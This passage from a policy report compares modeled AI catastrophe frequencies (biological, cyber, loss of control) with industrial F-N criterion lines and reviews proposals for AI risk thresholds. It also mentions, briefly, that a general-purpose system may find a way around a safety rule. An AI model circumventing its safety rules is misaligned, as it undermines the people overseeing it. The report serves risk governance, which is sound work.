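Converting financial losses to deaths for only one pathway can change how the pathways rank. Halstead and Righetti's survey implied a rate of about 0.12 a year for cyberattacks costing at least $10 billion. At $10 million per death, that loss equals 1,000 deaths. If an analyst put this rate in the cyber column without also converting the other pathways' harms, the total rate at 1,000 deaths would rise about 11-fold to 0.13 a year, and the cyber share from 9% to 92%.

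A pathway can also look more dangerous just because researchers have studied it more. Suppose two pathways each have a true rate of 0.01 a year, spread evenly over ten scenarios. If researchers have modeled eight scenarios for one and two for the other, the estimates will be 0.008 and 0.002. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that many current methods may in effect produce only lower bounds because they miss scenarios in this way. Cybersecurity has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, but biological misuse and loss of control have no equivalent. Analysts should therefore state what each pathway's estimate leaves out before ranking the pathways.

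Finally, two models of the same pathway both estimate the same frequency, so an analyst should average them instead of adding them. The result depends on whether the analyst averages death tolls or frequencies. Suppose a once-in-10,000-years disaster kills 27 million people in one model and 8.2 billion in another, because the second includes extinction. Averaging the death tolls gives about 4.1 billion, although killing half of humanity is not a likely outcome in either model. Averaging the frequencies at each death toll avoids this problem and gives an extinction rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, half the rate in the second model.

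### Automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research can speed up progress in biology, hacking and autonomy, but the research itself does not directly cause deaths. The risk profile should therefore account for it by changing the frequencies of the existing pathways, rather than by adding a separate row to the sum. The Royal Academy of Engineering calls this kind of link an amplification relationship, in which one hazard makes others more likely.

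Suppose automated research raises the chance that AI is above both biological thresholds in 2027 from 20% to 50%, doubles the cyber rate and triples the extinction rate. The total frequency at the 1,000-death level then rises from 0.0044 to 0.0083 a year. If there is a 25% chance that research becomes automated in time, the weighted average is 0.0054 a year. An analyst can publish the difference of 0.0039 between the totals with and without automation to show how much automation matters, but adding it to the 0.0083 would count the same events twice.

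Automated research is another shared cause that would raise all three frequencies at once, so it belongs in both the uncertainty band and the average.

### The UK National Risk Register

Britain's National Risk Register already profiles many different hazards. The July 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). It plots risks on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and the environment.

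The register is easier to read than an F-N curve, but its entries can't be added up to make one. Each entry is a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. This gives one point per risk and leaves out the far tail, which is the most important part of an AI curve. The top impact level, five, also has no upper limit, so an epidemic that killed 10,000 people in Britain would score the same as human extinction.

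Officials use the likelihood scale to assess malicious risks over two years, because these can change quickly, and other risks over five. A future pandemic has a likelihood of 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. The same band for a malicious attack means roughly 3–14% a year, so an analyst would have to convert both to annual frequencies before comparing them.

A score on the shared impact scale also doesn't show the type of harm, such as whether officials expect mainly deaths or mainly financial losses. For example, a cyberattack on water infrastructure scores "moderate", a level that covers up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

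Reviewers have criticized how the government's assessments handled combinations of risks. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the 2019 method and found that a single scenario could mask cumulative risk, because one hazard can take many forms. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios. It also found that planners had not adequately considered interconnected risks and a "domino effect", according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024). The 2026 guide still describes reasonable worst-case scenarios as the basis of the method.

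The government's treatment of AI is a more useful model. It classes AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a single emergency, and assesses it separately. Officials responsible for each risk must also show how chronic risks make emergencies worse. For example, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. This closely resembles the treatment of automated research above, although the register doesn't give a figure for how much AI adds to the total.

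### One curve or several

A combined curve prevents people from making a large risk look small by splitting it into pathways. Three pathways that each cause 0.004 disasters a year would all fall below a limit of 0.01, but their total of 0.012 would exceed it. The public bears the total risk, whichever pathway a disaster comes from.

But a single line doesn't show where its numbers came from. In the example, the biological curve has some evidence behind it, while the cyber curve and the extinction rate are only illustrative. Their total looks smooth, but its reliability changes abruptly at about 27 million deaths, where the extinction rate becomes the largest part of the total. The line also doesn't show what would reduce the risk. Screening orders for synthetic genetic material could lower the biological curve but wouldn't reduce the risk of a blackout.

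*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that different decisions need different models. The total curve is more useful for judging whether overall risk exceeds an acceptable limit, but it may be a poor guide to choosing safeguards, for which the separate pathway curves are more useful.

The 2027 graph should therefore show the biological and cyber curves as thin lines and their sum as a thicker one. A second thick line would add the extinction rate, with the range of estimates in the separate panel beside it. A note should give the chance of two or more disasters in one year, with and without a shared cause, because readers can't work that out from the curves.

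## Comparing the curve with industrial criterion lines

The combined curve lies far above the lines that regulators use for chemical plants and dams. Those lines were drawn for single sites, and mostly for accidents with at most about a thousand deaths. The comparison is meaningful for AI only to the extent that the lines remain valid when extended to the whole world and to millions of deaths.

### Four lines and what they cover

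Britain's line is based on a single point: HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk barely tolerable after improvements and Parliament discussed studies of it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extends the point with a slope of −1, giving F(N) = 0.01 / N. Under that guidance, inspectors did not force operators to reduce a risk on the grounds of societal risk alone, meaning the risk of many deaths in one accident.

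The Dutch line, F(N) = 0.001 / N², is steeper, with frequency falling by a factor of 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid* (2024) describes it as a reference value for officials to weigh, not a limit. A separate line, ten times higher, applies to each kilometer of a transport route.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which is responsible for 360 dams and dikes, uses a criterion line that eventually levels off. It does so because spending more on one dam would at some point take money from others that are more likely to fail, according to the Bureau's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022). The agency makes no claim about what society should tolerate. Its chart plots the probability of a failure against the deaths from that failure, instead of F(N), so comparisons with an F-N curve are approximate. New South Wales law is firmer and requires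 owners of certain dams to calculate a societal risk rating, according to Dams Safety NSW's *Societal and individual risk rating methodology* (2019).

The Hong Kong Planning Department describes a cut-off in Hong Kong's upper line, a vertical line at 1,000 deaths that extends down to a frequency of 1 in a billion a year. Hung and Lee (2020) explain in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* that the cut-off keeps hazardous installations away from crowded districts. They regard anything rarer than 1 in a billion a year as effectively not credible.

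| Line | Permitted frequency per year | What one line covers | Status | Highest death toll specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.01 / N | One major industrial activity | Guidance | 50 |
| Netherlands | 0.001 / N² | One activity with hazardous substances | Reference value | 1,000 |
| US dams | 10⁻⁴ up to 10 deaths, then 0.001 / N, then 10⁻⁶ from 1,000 deaths | One dam facility | Agency guideline | No maximum |
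| Hong Kong | 10⁻⁹ beyond 1,000 deaths | One hazardous installation | Administrative guideline, though some projects need an assessment by law | 1,000 |

### The curves against the lines

The next table extends each line to death tolls far beyond those its regulator had in mind.

| | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK line | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Dutch line | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
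| US dam line | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Hong Kong line | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Biological curve without AI help | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Biological curve with AI help | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Combined curve | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 5.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50, so the UK line permits one such event in 5,000 × 20,000 = 100 million years. The biological estimate without AI help is 75,000 times that frequency, and the combined curve is about 535,000 times it. These ratios depend heavily on the line chosen, as the same biological estimate is 750 times the US dam line and 750 billion times the Dutch one.

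At a death toll equal to the whole population, both biological curves are below the UK line. They fall below it only where the fitted lognormal has become unreliable, so this is not reassuring. The combined curve at that death toll is 82 million times the UK line, entirely because of the illustrative extinction rate.

### From one site to the whole world

HSE's "single major industrial activity" can be one company's chemical units at one location, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The AI curve covers the whole world, so comparing the two directly holds AI to a stricter standard. Since frequencies add, a society that tolerates 1,000 sites, each on the UK line, tolerates a total frequency of 10 / N a year. At a million deaths, that total is 10⁻⁵ a year, and the biological estimate without AI help is still 75 times higher.

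But the number 1,000 is arbitrary, and other choices lead to very different results.

| Number of sites | Limit at 1 million deaths | Biological estimate ÷ limit, without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 75,000 | 525,000 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 7,500 | 52,500 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 75 | 525 |
| 170,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.4 | 3 |

The multiplier of ten has a precedent in Dutch policy from the 1980s, which limited a person's risk of death from major accidents to 10⁻⁶ a year for one activity and 10⁻⁵ for all activities together, according to *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. In practice, officials assumed that nobody was exposed to more than ten sources and checked only the single-activity limit, and later regulations dropped the combined one. These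 limits applied to the risk to individuals, not to large accidents, but they are a rare official attempt to limit the total risk from several activities.

The last row assumes the world has as many major-hazard sites per person as Britain, which has had about 1,400. On that assumption, the biological estimate meets the criterion only without AI help.

This offers little reassurance, because hardly any chemical site could kill a million people, so 170,000 of them might add almost nothing to the real frequency at that death toll. The multiplied line therefore allows a frequency that the sites could never reach. Regulators also don't necessarily accept the total that their lines imply. Bureau of Reclamation staff track risk by facility, not for all the dams on a river or for the city below them. If 360 separate facilities each had a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ a year, one would fail every 28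 years on average, and the guideline for a single dam doesn't cover whether that is acceptable.

### Pandemics, attacks and slow disasters

Natural pandemics also exceed the criterion lines. At least two since 1918, that year's influenza and Covid-19, have each killed more than a million people. Two in 108 years is about 0.019 a year, which is nearly two million times the UK line and 1,900 times the line for 1,000 sites.

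This shows that a risk can exceed the UK line without being larger than the risks people already live with. It doesn't show that the line is too strict, because a natural pandemic has no operator who could shut it down, and HSE proposed its criterion particularly for hazards that people have some choice about accepting. HSE considers F-N curves useful for comparing man-made accidents with natural disasters, and the biological numbers look less extreme in that comparison. Deliberate epidemics with at least a million deaths would be about 4% as frequent as natural ones if the attackers had no AI help, and 28% as frequent if they did. Even at the higher figure, most such epidemics would still be natural, though a 28% increase in the frequency of events as bad as Covid-19 would not be trivial.

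The Dutch line is a particularly poor match for the biological pathway because the official calculations would exclude a deliberate epidemic on several grounds. RIVM explains that they leave out terrorism and sabotage because the probability of such acts is hard to estimate and can change from year to year with the geopolitical situation. One can also regard an attack as part of the country's risk rather than the company's. The calculations count only people who die within two to three weeks of exposure, and they omit accidents that take more than a few hours to develop, assuming there is time to evacuate.

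### Extending a line past its range

Extending the UK line from 50 deaths to a million stretches it by more than four orders of magnitude, and extending it to the world's population stretches it by more than eight. None of the four regulators offers any support for extending a line that far. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a stadium crowd crush, which are much more like a chemical accident than an AI catastrophe is.

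The UK, Dutch and US dam lines are roughly comparable within their normal range, differing by a factor of 100 at 10 deaths. They differ by a factor of a billion at a million deaths, and by almost 10¹⁷ if the whole population dies. These larger differences are an unintended result of slopes that officials picked for much smaller accidents.

The extended lines also have strange implications for extinction. The UK line would permit it once in 820 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe. No evidence about AI could establish a rate that low, so neither a careful developer nor a reckless one could show that it met the limit. The US dam line is too lenient. It would permit the deaths of 8.2 billion people at a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, or 8,200 expected deaths a year, whereas the sloping part of the same line permits 0.001 a year per dam. The line was designed to help divide a repair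 budget among dams, not to determine how much extinction risk is tolerable.

Hong Kong's cut-off is the easiest of the four to extend because it needs no slope beyond 1,000 deaths. It effectively requires that larger disasters not be credible. Hong Kong's regulators also lost a court case that is relevant to AI. Hung and Lee describe a proposed aviation fuel depot whose hazard assessment identified the sudden loss of a tank's entire contents but did not quantify it because it seemed extremely unlikely. A neighboring steel mill objected, and in 2006 Hong Kong's highest court quashed the depot's environmental permit. The ruling depended on the requirements of a particular law, but an analyst who omits loss of control from a graph because it seems too unlikely is making a similar choice.

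### Limits on each person's risk

Regulators also limit an individual's yearly risk of death. These limits don't have to be extended to larger death tolls because they don't depend on how many people die at once. HSE sets the limit for members of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, and Hong Kong sets it at 1 in 100,000.

To compare AI risk with these limits, we divide expected deaths per year by the world's population. The biological curve gives each person an average risk of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year without AI help and 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ with it. Both are below the limits. The illustrative extinction rate of 10⁻⁴ a year gives each person the same annual risk, which equals HSE's limit and is ten times Hong Kong's.

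This is a fairer test of extinction than any of the extended lines, and it reverses part of the earlier result. The biological pathway fails the F-N comparison badly but passes here because its deaths would be spread over such a large population. The test is imperfect because both regulators had in mind people exposed to an industrial hazard, and an average can hide a much higher risk in some countries. The test also leaves out whatever makes extinction worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths.

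Whether extinction risk meets the limits depends almost entirely on which estimate is used. If all the published loss-of-control risk were extinction risk, the estimates would range from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻² a year. The lowest is below both individual risk limits, and the highest is 300 times HSE's limit.

### Which percentile to compare

The mean is the best single value to compare with a criterion line, as it is for other decisions. The Bureau of Reclamation plots best estimates and draws uncertainty bands around the total. It no longer calculates those bands by adding the lower and upper bounds for each type of failure, partly because percentiles don't generally add.

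The choice of percentile doesn't affect the result when the whole band lies on one side of the criterion line. With AI help, even the 5th percentile of the biological curve at a million deaths, 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, is 75,000 times the single-site UK limit. The choice matters for the most generous rescaled limit, 1.7 × 10⁻³ a year, because the 5th percentile is below it while the median (6.9 × 10⁻³) and the mean (1.7 × 10⁻²) are above it. Under the fitted distribution, the true frequency has an 85% chance of exceeding this limit with AI help and about a 30% chance without it.

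If the band straddles the line, better information could change the verdict. The Bureau of Reclamation calls this low confidence and treats it as a reason to investigate before paying for major work. When confidence is high and the risk is above the line, the priority is to reduce the risk. This approach suggests the following rule for AI.

| Position of the 90% band | Verdict | What should follow |
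|---|---|---|
| Entirely above the line | Fails | Reduce the risk or stop the activity |
| Straddles, with the mean above | Not shown to be tolerable | Add interim safeguards and do research that could change the verdict |
| Straddles, with the mean below | Provisionally tolerable | Continue, with practicable safeguards and a date for the next review |
| Entirely below the line | Tolerable | Keep reducing the risk where practicable |

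The review date matters more for AI than for dams, because an AI curve goes out of date faster. Without a deadline, a developer could keep calling for more research while the risk rose.

A safety margin also helps. The Bureau of Reclamation's rule of thumb is that a dam's mean estimated risk should be no more than a tenth of the guideline after a safety modification. In the biological band, the 95th percentile is a little under four times the mean, so the whole band would be below the line if the mean were a tenth of it.

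Industrial regulators also deal with uncertainty by prescribing a standard method, which AI lacks. In 2001, Dutch consultants were getting different results for the same kind of site despite sharing a manual. The government later prescribed a single computer program and fixed failure rates, and RIVM notes that analysts may not substitute their own. The results can be quite unlike a real accident, but sites are at least assessed the same way. Two analysts of AI risk could reach different verdicts simply because they used different methods.

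### Responding to a failed comparison

Comparing only the marginal risk with the line barely changes the result. AI help adds 4.5 × 10⁻³ a year to the frequency of epidemics with at least a million deaths, which is 450,000 times the single-site UK limit and 450 times the limit for 1,000 sites. Even a small marginal risk may not be acceptable if the existing risk is too high. When the Bureau of Reclamation considers changing a dam for reasons other than safety, it wants no appreciable increase in risk, and it typically also wants the existing risk to be below the guideline.

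A second option is to draw a new line for AI. The Canvey Island limit had some legitimacy because politicians had examined a real site, with known benefits, and decided that its risk was just tolerable. There is no equivalent case for AI, because its benefits are harder to predict than those of a chemical plant and its risks extend to people who may never use it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, and would have to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to consider the cost of safeguards and how to treat uncertainty.

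Whoever draws the line should choose it before seeing which estimates would pass. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-era biological attacks with a million or more deaths had to be at most a tenth as frequent as natural pandemics of that size. The estimate for biological attacks without AI help would fall below the resulting limit of 1.9 × 10⁻³ a year, but the estimate with AI help would exceed it by a factor of nearly three. Changing "a tenth" to "a third" would let both pass, and it would be easy to justify that change after seeing the estimates.

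A new line could also be stricter for new hazards. HSE uses different criteria when advising on new housing near a chemical plant, because refusing permission costs little compared with fixing the same problem after people have moved in. Similarly, withholding an AI model is far easier than withdrawing one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The third response is to use the line to rank safety measures instead of as a pass-or-fail test. Dutch officials already calculate an "exceedance factor", the largest ratio of a curve to the line at any death toll. For AI, the ranking can depend on the shape of the line. Suppose one measure would halve the biological rate and another would halve the extinction rate. Under the UK line, the ratio is largest at a death toll equal to the whole population, so the extinction measure halves the factor and the biological measure leaves it unchanged.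 Under the US dam line, the ratio is largest at 1,000 deaths, so the biological measure reduces the factor by 45% and the extinction measure reduces it by less than 1%.

A better approach would be to compare measures by how many expected deaths each prevents for its cost, with extinction shown separately. HSE also came to prefer expected deaths as a guide for inspectors, after research questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents. Rankings can also be misused. The Bureau of Reclamation forbids engineers to remove standard safety features just because the estimated risk would stay below the guideline. Developers should not be able to remove basic safeguards for that reason either.

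The last response is to accept the failure and conclude that the activity is intolerable. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online collection of safety limits for bridges, aircraft, nuclear plants and other technologies, comes close to this position. It argues that tolerance for risk from superintelligence should be much lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper, because everyone's life is at stake and there are no second chances. It also assumes that humanity does not need superintelligence to avert any looming threat to its survival. People who expect AI to prevent other catastrophes would reject that assumption and want the graph to include the avoided deaths as well.

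Industrial practice allows bans, but they are rare. HSE considers them when no control measure inspires confidence, or when society won't accept the risk even though experts think the controls are adequate. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967 because exposure was so hard to control. A ban is not enough when a hazard is already widespread, as asbestos was, because someone also has to deal with what is already there. The same would be true of dangerous AI models whose weights are public.

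The extended F-N lines are too weak a basis for banning AI, since they would rule out almost any activity that could conceivably cause extinction. The limits on individual risk support a narrower version of the argument. Someone who believes that a particular AI project has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing everyone believes that it exposes each member of the public to a risk HSE would not tolerate from a factory. To defend the project, they would have to argue that its benefits justify a weaker standard than factories must meet, or that stopping it would leave people in greater danger.

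## How AI risk management proposals would use such a curve

Several researchers want estimates like these to play a formal part in decisions about AI, but few would use a curve to decide whether a company may release a model. Most would use it for more modest purposes, such as working out where to set simpler limits.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues include an F-N diagram as one way to draw a risk threshold, and compare risk thresholds with two simpler kinds of limit. A compute threshold, based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer study. A capability threshold is a better guide, but the harm also depends on how many people would misuse the capability and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold limits the harm itself and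 is the hardest to check.

Their solution is to use the risk threshold to set the capability threshold. Someone decides how much risk is tolerable, models the pathways to harm, and finds the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. For example, suppose a regulator tolerates biological attacks with a million or more deaths at a rate of 0.002 a year. The estimate without AI help is 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, which passes, but the estimate with AI help is 5.25 × 10⁻³. A model that crosses Righetti's two capability thresholds would therefore need safeguards. If a is the share of would-be attackers who can use the capability, the limit holds as long as

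7.5 × 10⁻⁴ + a × (5.25 × 10⁻³ − 7.5 × 10⁻⁴) ≤ 0.002,

so the safeguards have to keep a at or below 28%. The developer would then test the model's capabilities and its safeguards, without having to estimate the frequency of epidemics for each release.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. A limit on deaths or damage puts biological and cyber risks on one scale, so a company is less likely to spend heavily on the smaller risk. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide that an estimate is acceptable after seeing it. Regulators also don't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be outdated, and developers have a reason to invent better ones.

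One objection is that people can use AI for almost anything, so its developers can't be responsible for every consequence. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem and don't hold people liable for everything they cause. A regulator could similarly limit the threshold to certain harms, such as large single events where no other company stands between the developer and the harm.

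How strict a limit should be depends on how many harms it covers. US rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them. An AI limit that applied to each of the three pathways separately would likewise have to be about a third of a limit on their total.

Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the estimates, if it had good reason to distrust them or if the capability had large benefits. This is reasonable while the estimates are poor, but it makes the threshold closer to advice than to a limit,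 because the company can override it on its own judgment.

### Developers estimate and regulators decide

Touzet and colleagues outline one option that would give regulators more control. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with tolerances set in advance before certifying a system for deployment. They leave open who the auditors should be, whether the results should be public, and whether AI needs an international standards body like those for aviation and nuclear power.

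They also wouldn't rely on probabilities alone. The five fields they studied (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) all combine probabilities with pass-or-fail requirements. An airliner, for example, has to be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety program goes further and doesn't use probabilistic estimates to certify submarines, because nobody can verify them. It accepts only evidence from observations, measurements or tests, which would rule out the upper end of an AI curve.

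Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, which would require proof that a system can't cause them. Nobody can prove this for today's models, because developers can't list all the ways a general-purpose system might fail, and the system may find a way around a safety rule. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI. Until that succeeds, regulators could apply pass-or-fail tests to individual safeguards, such as defenses against theft of a model's weights. But passing wouldn't reduce the probability of catastrophe to zero, so AI regulators would have to rely on probabilistic estimates more than submarine inspectors do, even though the estimates are worse.

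### Broad classes and false precision

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad classes of severity and likelihood because critics of quantitative estimates often object that a figure such as 5.25 × 10⁻³ suggests more knowledge than anyone has. Assessors write out scenarios in a spreadsheet and assign each one a severity class and a likelihood class. The six severity classes start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, and most likelihood classes span a factor of ten. A matrix then converts each pair of classes into a risk level from 0 to 9.

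The table applies this matrix to the biological curve, using a one-year period.

| Deaths in one epidemic | Per year without AI help | Risk level | Per year with AI help | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 3.5 million | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 6 | 8.4 × 10⁻³ | 6 |
| 3.5 million to 500 million | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 7 |

AI help makes epidemics in the first row seven times as frequent, but the risk level doesn't change, because both frequencies fall between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Publishing the estimate and its range next to the risk level would show the increase without claiming much more precision.

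The tool's summary also gives the highest risk level instead of a total, so twenty scenarios at level 6 get the same summary as one. But Wisakanto and colleagues also keep a tally of scenarios by severity and likelihood. If the scenarios don't overlap, an analyst could build a rough F-N curve from this tally by adding up the frequencies of scenarios at or above each severity. That curve would probably be too high, because the tool keeps the highest well-supported estimate when assessors disagree.

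The matrix also converts between deaths and money inconsistently. The class that starts at 40,000 deaths also starts at $40 billion in damage, or $1 million per death, while the classes on either side imply $10 million per death. A $50 billion cyberattack that killed nobody would therefore rank with an epidemic that killed 50,000 people. The matrix also doesn't specify which levels are acceptable.

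### Expected harm and the hidden tail

Anterola and colleagues use expected annual harm instead of a curve. For each of ten kinds of cyberattack, they multiply the number of extra attempts due to AI by the chance of success and the cost of each success. For example, they assume that 80 million phishing attempts a year would happen anyway and that a model like Mythos Preview adds 20%. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion. Publishing the weights would double that total, while limiting access to vetted users would cut it to $0.32 billion, below their $1 billion reference.

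A single total is easy to compare with a limit, but it shows very little about the tail, where the catastrophes are. We can estimate the tail from Anterola and colleagues' inputs if we assume that every successful attack costs the average for its kind. Only two of the ten kinds, disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and a national-scale compromise ($10 billion), cost more than $1 billion per attack. AI adds 0.0024 attacks a year of the first kind and 0.00024 of the second, or about one extra billion-dollar attack every 380 years. Those attacks account for only about $10 million of the $67.9 billion total.

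The same exercise shows that the baseline implies 1.2 attacks a year costing $10 billion each without any help from AI, which is about 30 times the historical rate if NotPetya was the only such attack in 26 years. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the inputs to add up to $500 billion, so the split between small and large attacks isn't evidence of how often each occurs.

Expected harm is still useful because it is easy to add across pathways and to compare with the cost of a safeguard. It includes the tail if the model behind it does, but a single figure can hide how much the tail contributes. Finance has a partial remedy for this. As Touzet and colleagues explain, a bank can report the loss it expects to exceed on only 5% of days, along with the average loss on those days. An AI developer could similarly report how much of its expected harm comes from incidents above a stated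 size.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. This limit does not depend on the dollar figures. In tests, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never completed it. OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-5.5 because the model had reached a cyber threshold in the company's policy. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, but the company still limited access to Mythos Preview.

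For biology, they conclude that there is too little evidence to set a minimum standard. Nobody has observed a sophisticated modern attack, so the estimates can't be checked against real outcomes. They also found no test that covers the whole process, is still hard for current models and has been validated by several organizations. They describe what a future limit might require, such as the chance of success doubling at the 90th percentile of simulations, with the improvement concentrated in the hardest steps.

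Righetti built a quantitative model from much the same evidence. The two positions are compatible, because a rough curve can show which inputs need more research even if it is too weak to justify stopping a release. A company that lost money because of a limit would challenge every number used to set it.

### Single-number limits

Some researchers have suggested a single limit that covers only the worst outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commented on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that companies should prove they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. The illustrative extinction rate of 10⁻⁴ a year is 10,000 times that limit, and even the lowest published estimate used in the loss-of-control range, about 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, is about 600 times it.

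Russell's limit is clear and specifies a time period, but a company could never prove from its safety record that it had met the limit. The upper bound on the annual probability of a catastrophe is 3 divided by the number of years without one, so the proof would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. It would instead have to come from understanding how the system works, which Touzet and colleagues also want.

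Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposes calculating a "Compton constant", the chance that people lose control of superintelligent AI. It is named after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the US atomic bomb project, who later recalled that the project would have stopped if the odds of the bomb destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. The Compton constant is a probability to estimate, and it doesn't include an acceptable limit or a time period. It is closest to q, the chance that a one-time transition to advanced AI ends in catastrophe. If q were three in a million and the transition had a 10% chance of happening in 2027, the risk for that year would be 3 × 10⁻⁷.

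Neither number covers disasters that humanity survives and recovers from. A developer could meet Russell's limit even if someone used its model to help start an epidemic that killed ten million people.

### What companies and regulators require now

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The commitments allowed them to define these thresholds by capabilities instead of risk estimates, and most have done so. The three policies that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026 contain no acceptable frequency:

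- Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but doesn't give an amount.
- OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds call for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. The policy does not put a number on "significantly", and Anthropic has acknowledged that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower of its two thresholds.

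The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to asking for a curve. It asks companies to model severe risks and estimate their probability and severity, but the estimates can be in words rather than numbers. Companies also have to define tiers of risk in advance, mainly by capability, and decide which are acceptable. The code doesn't set an acceptable frequency.

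In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity is also far removed from harm, so estimating the risk allowed by a given perplexity limit would still require a capability-conditional curve.

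| Proposal or policy | What the limit refers to | Does it state an acceptable frequency? |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Likelihood and severity of harm | No, they leave the value to others |
| Touzet and colleagues | A tolerance set by regulators | No |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Risk levels from 0 to 9 | No, they classify likelihoods but set no limit |
| Anterola and colleagues | Completing a simulated attack, with $1 billion of expected harm a year as a reference | No |
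| Russell | Annual risk of losing control | Yes, one in a hundred million |
| Tegmark | Chance of losing control | No |
| EU code | Risk tiers, mainly by capability | No |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI policies | Capabilities, or harm in words | No |
| OpenAI's November proposal | Perplexity | No |

### Whether risk limits are feasible

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains why the industry prefers capability thresholds to risk thresholds. It accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to effects on society. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have extensive data and understand how aircraft fail. But AI has little historical data, may fail in unprecedented ways and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum therefore considers capability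 thresholds an effective compromise for now, though it acknowledges that they can miss how people use a system after its release.

These difficulties are real, as Koessler and colleagues largely agree, but a capability threshold doesn't avoid them. A company that treats one capability as too dangerous and another as acceptable has made a judgment about likelihood and severity, even if it never wrote it down. A rough curve at least lets other people see that judgment and dispute it. The forum represents the companies that risk limits would constrain, so its doubts should be considered but not treated as decisive.

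### The incentive to report low numbers

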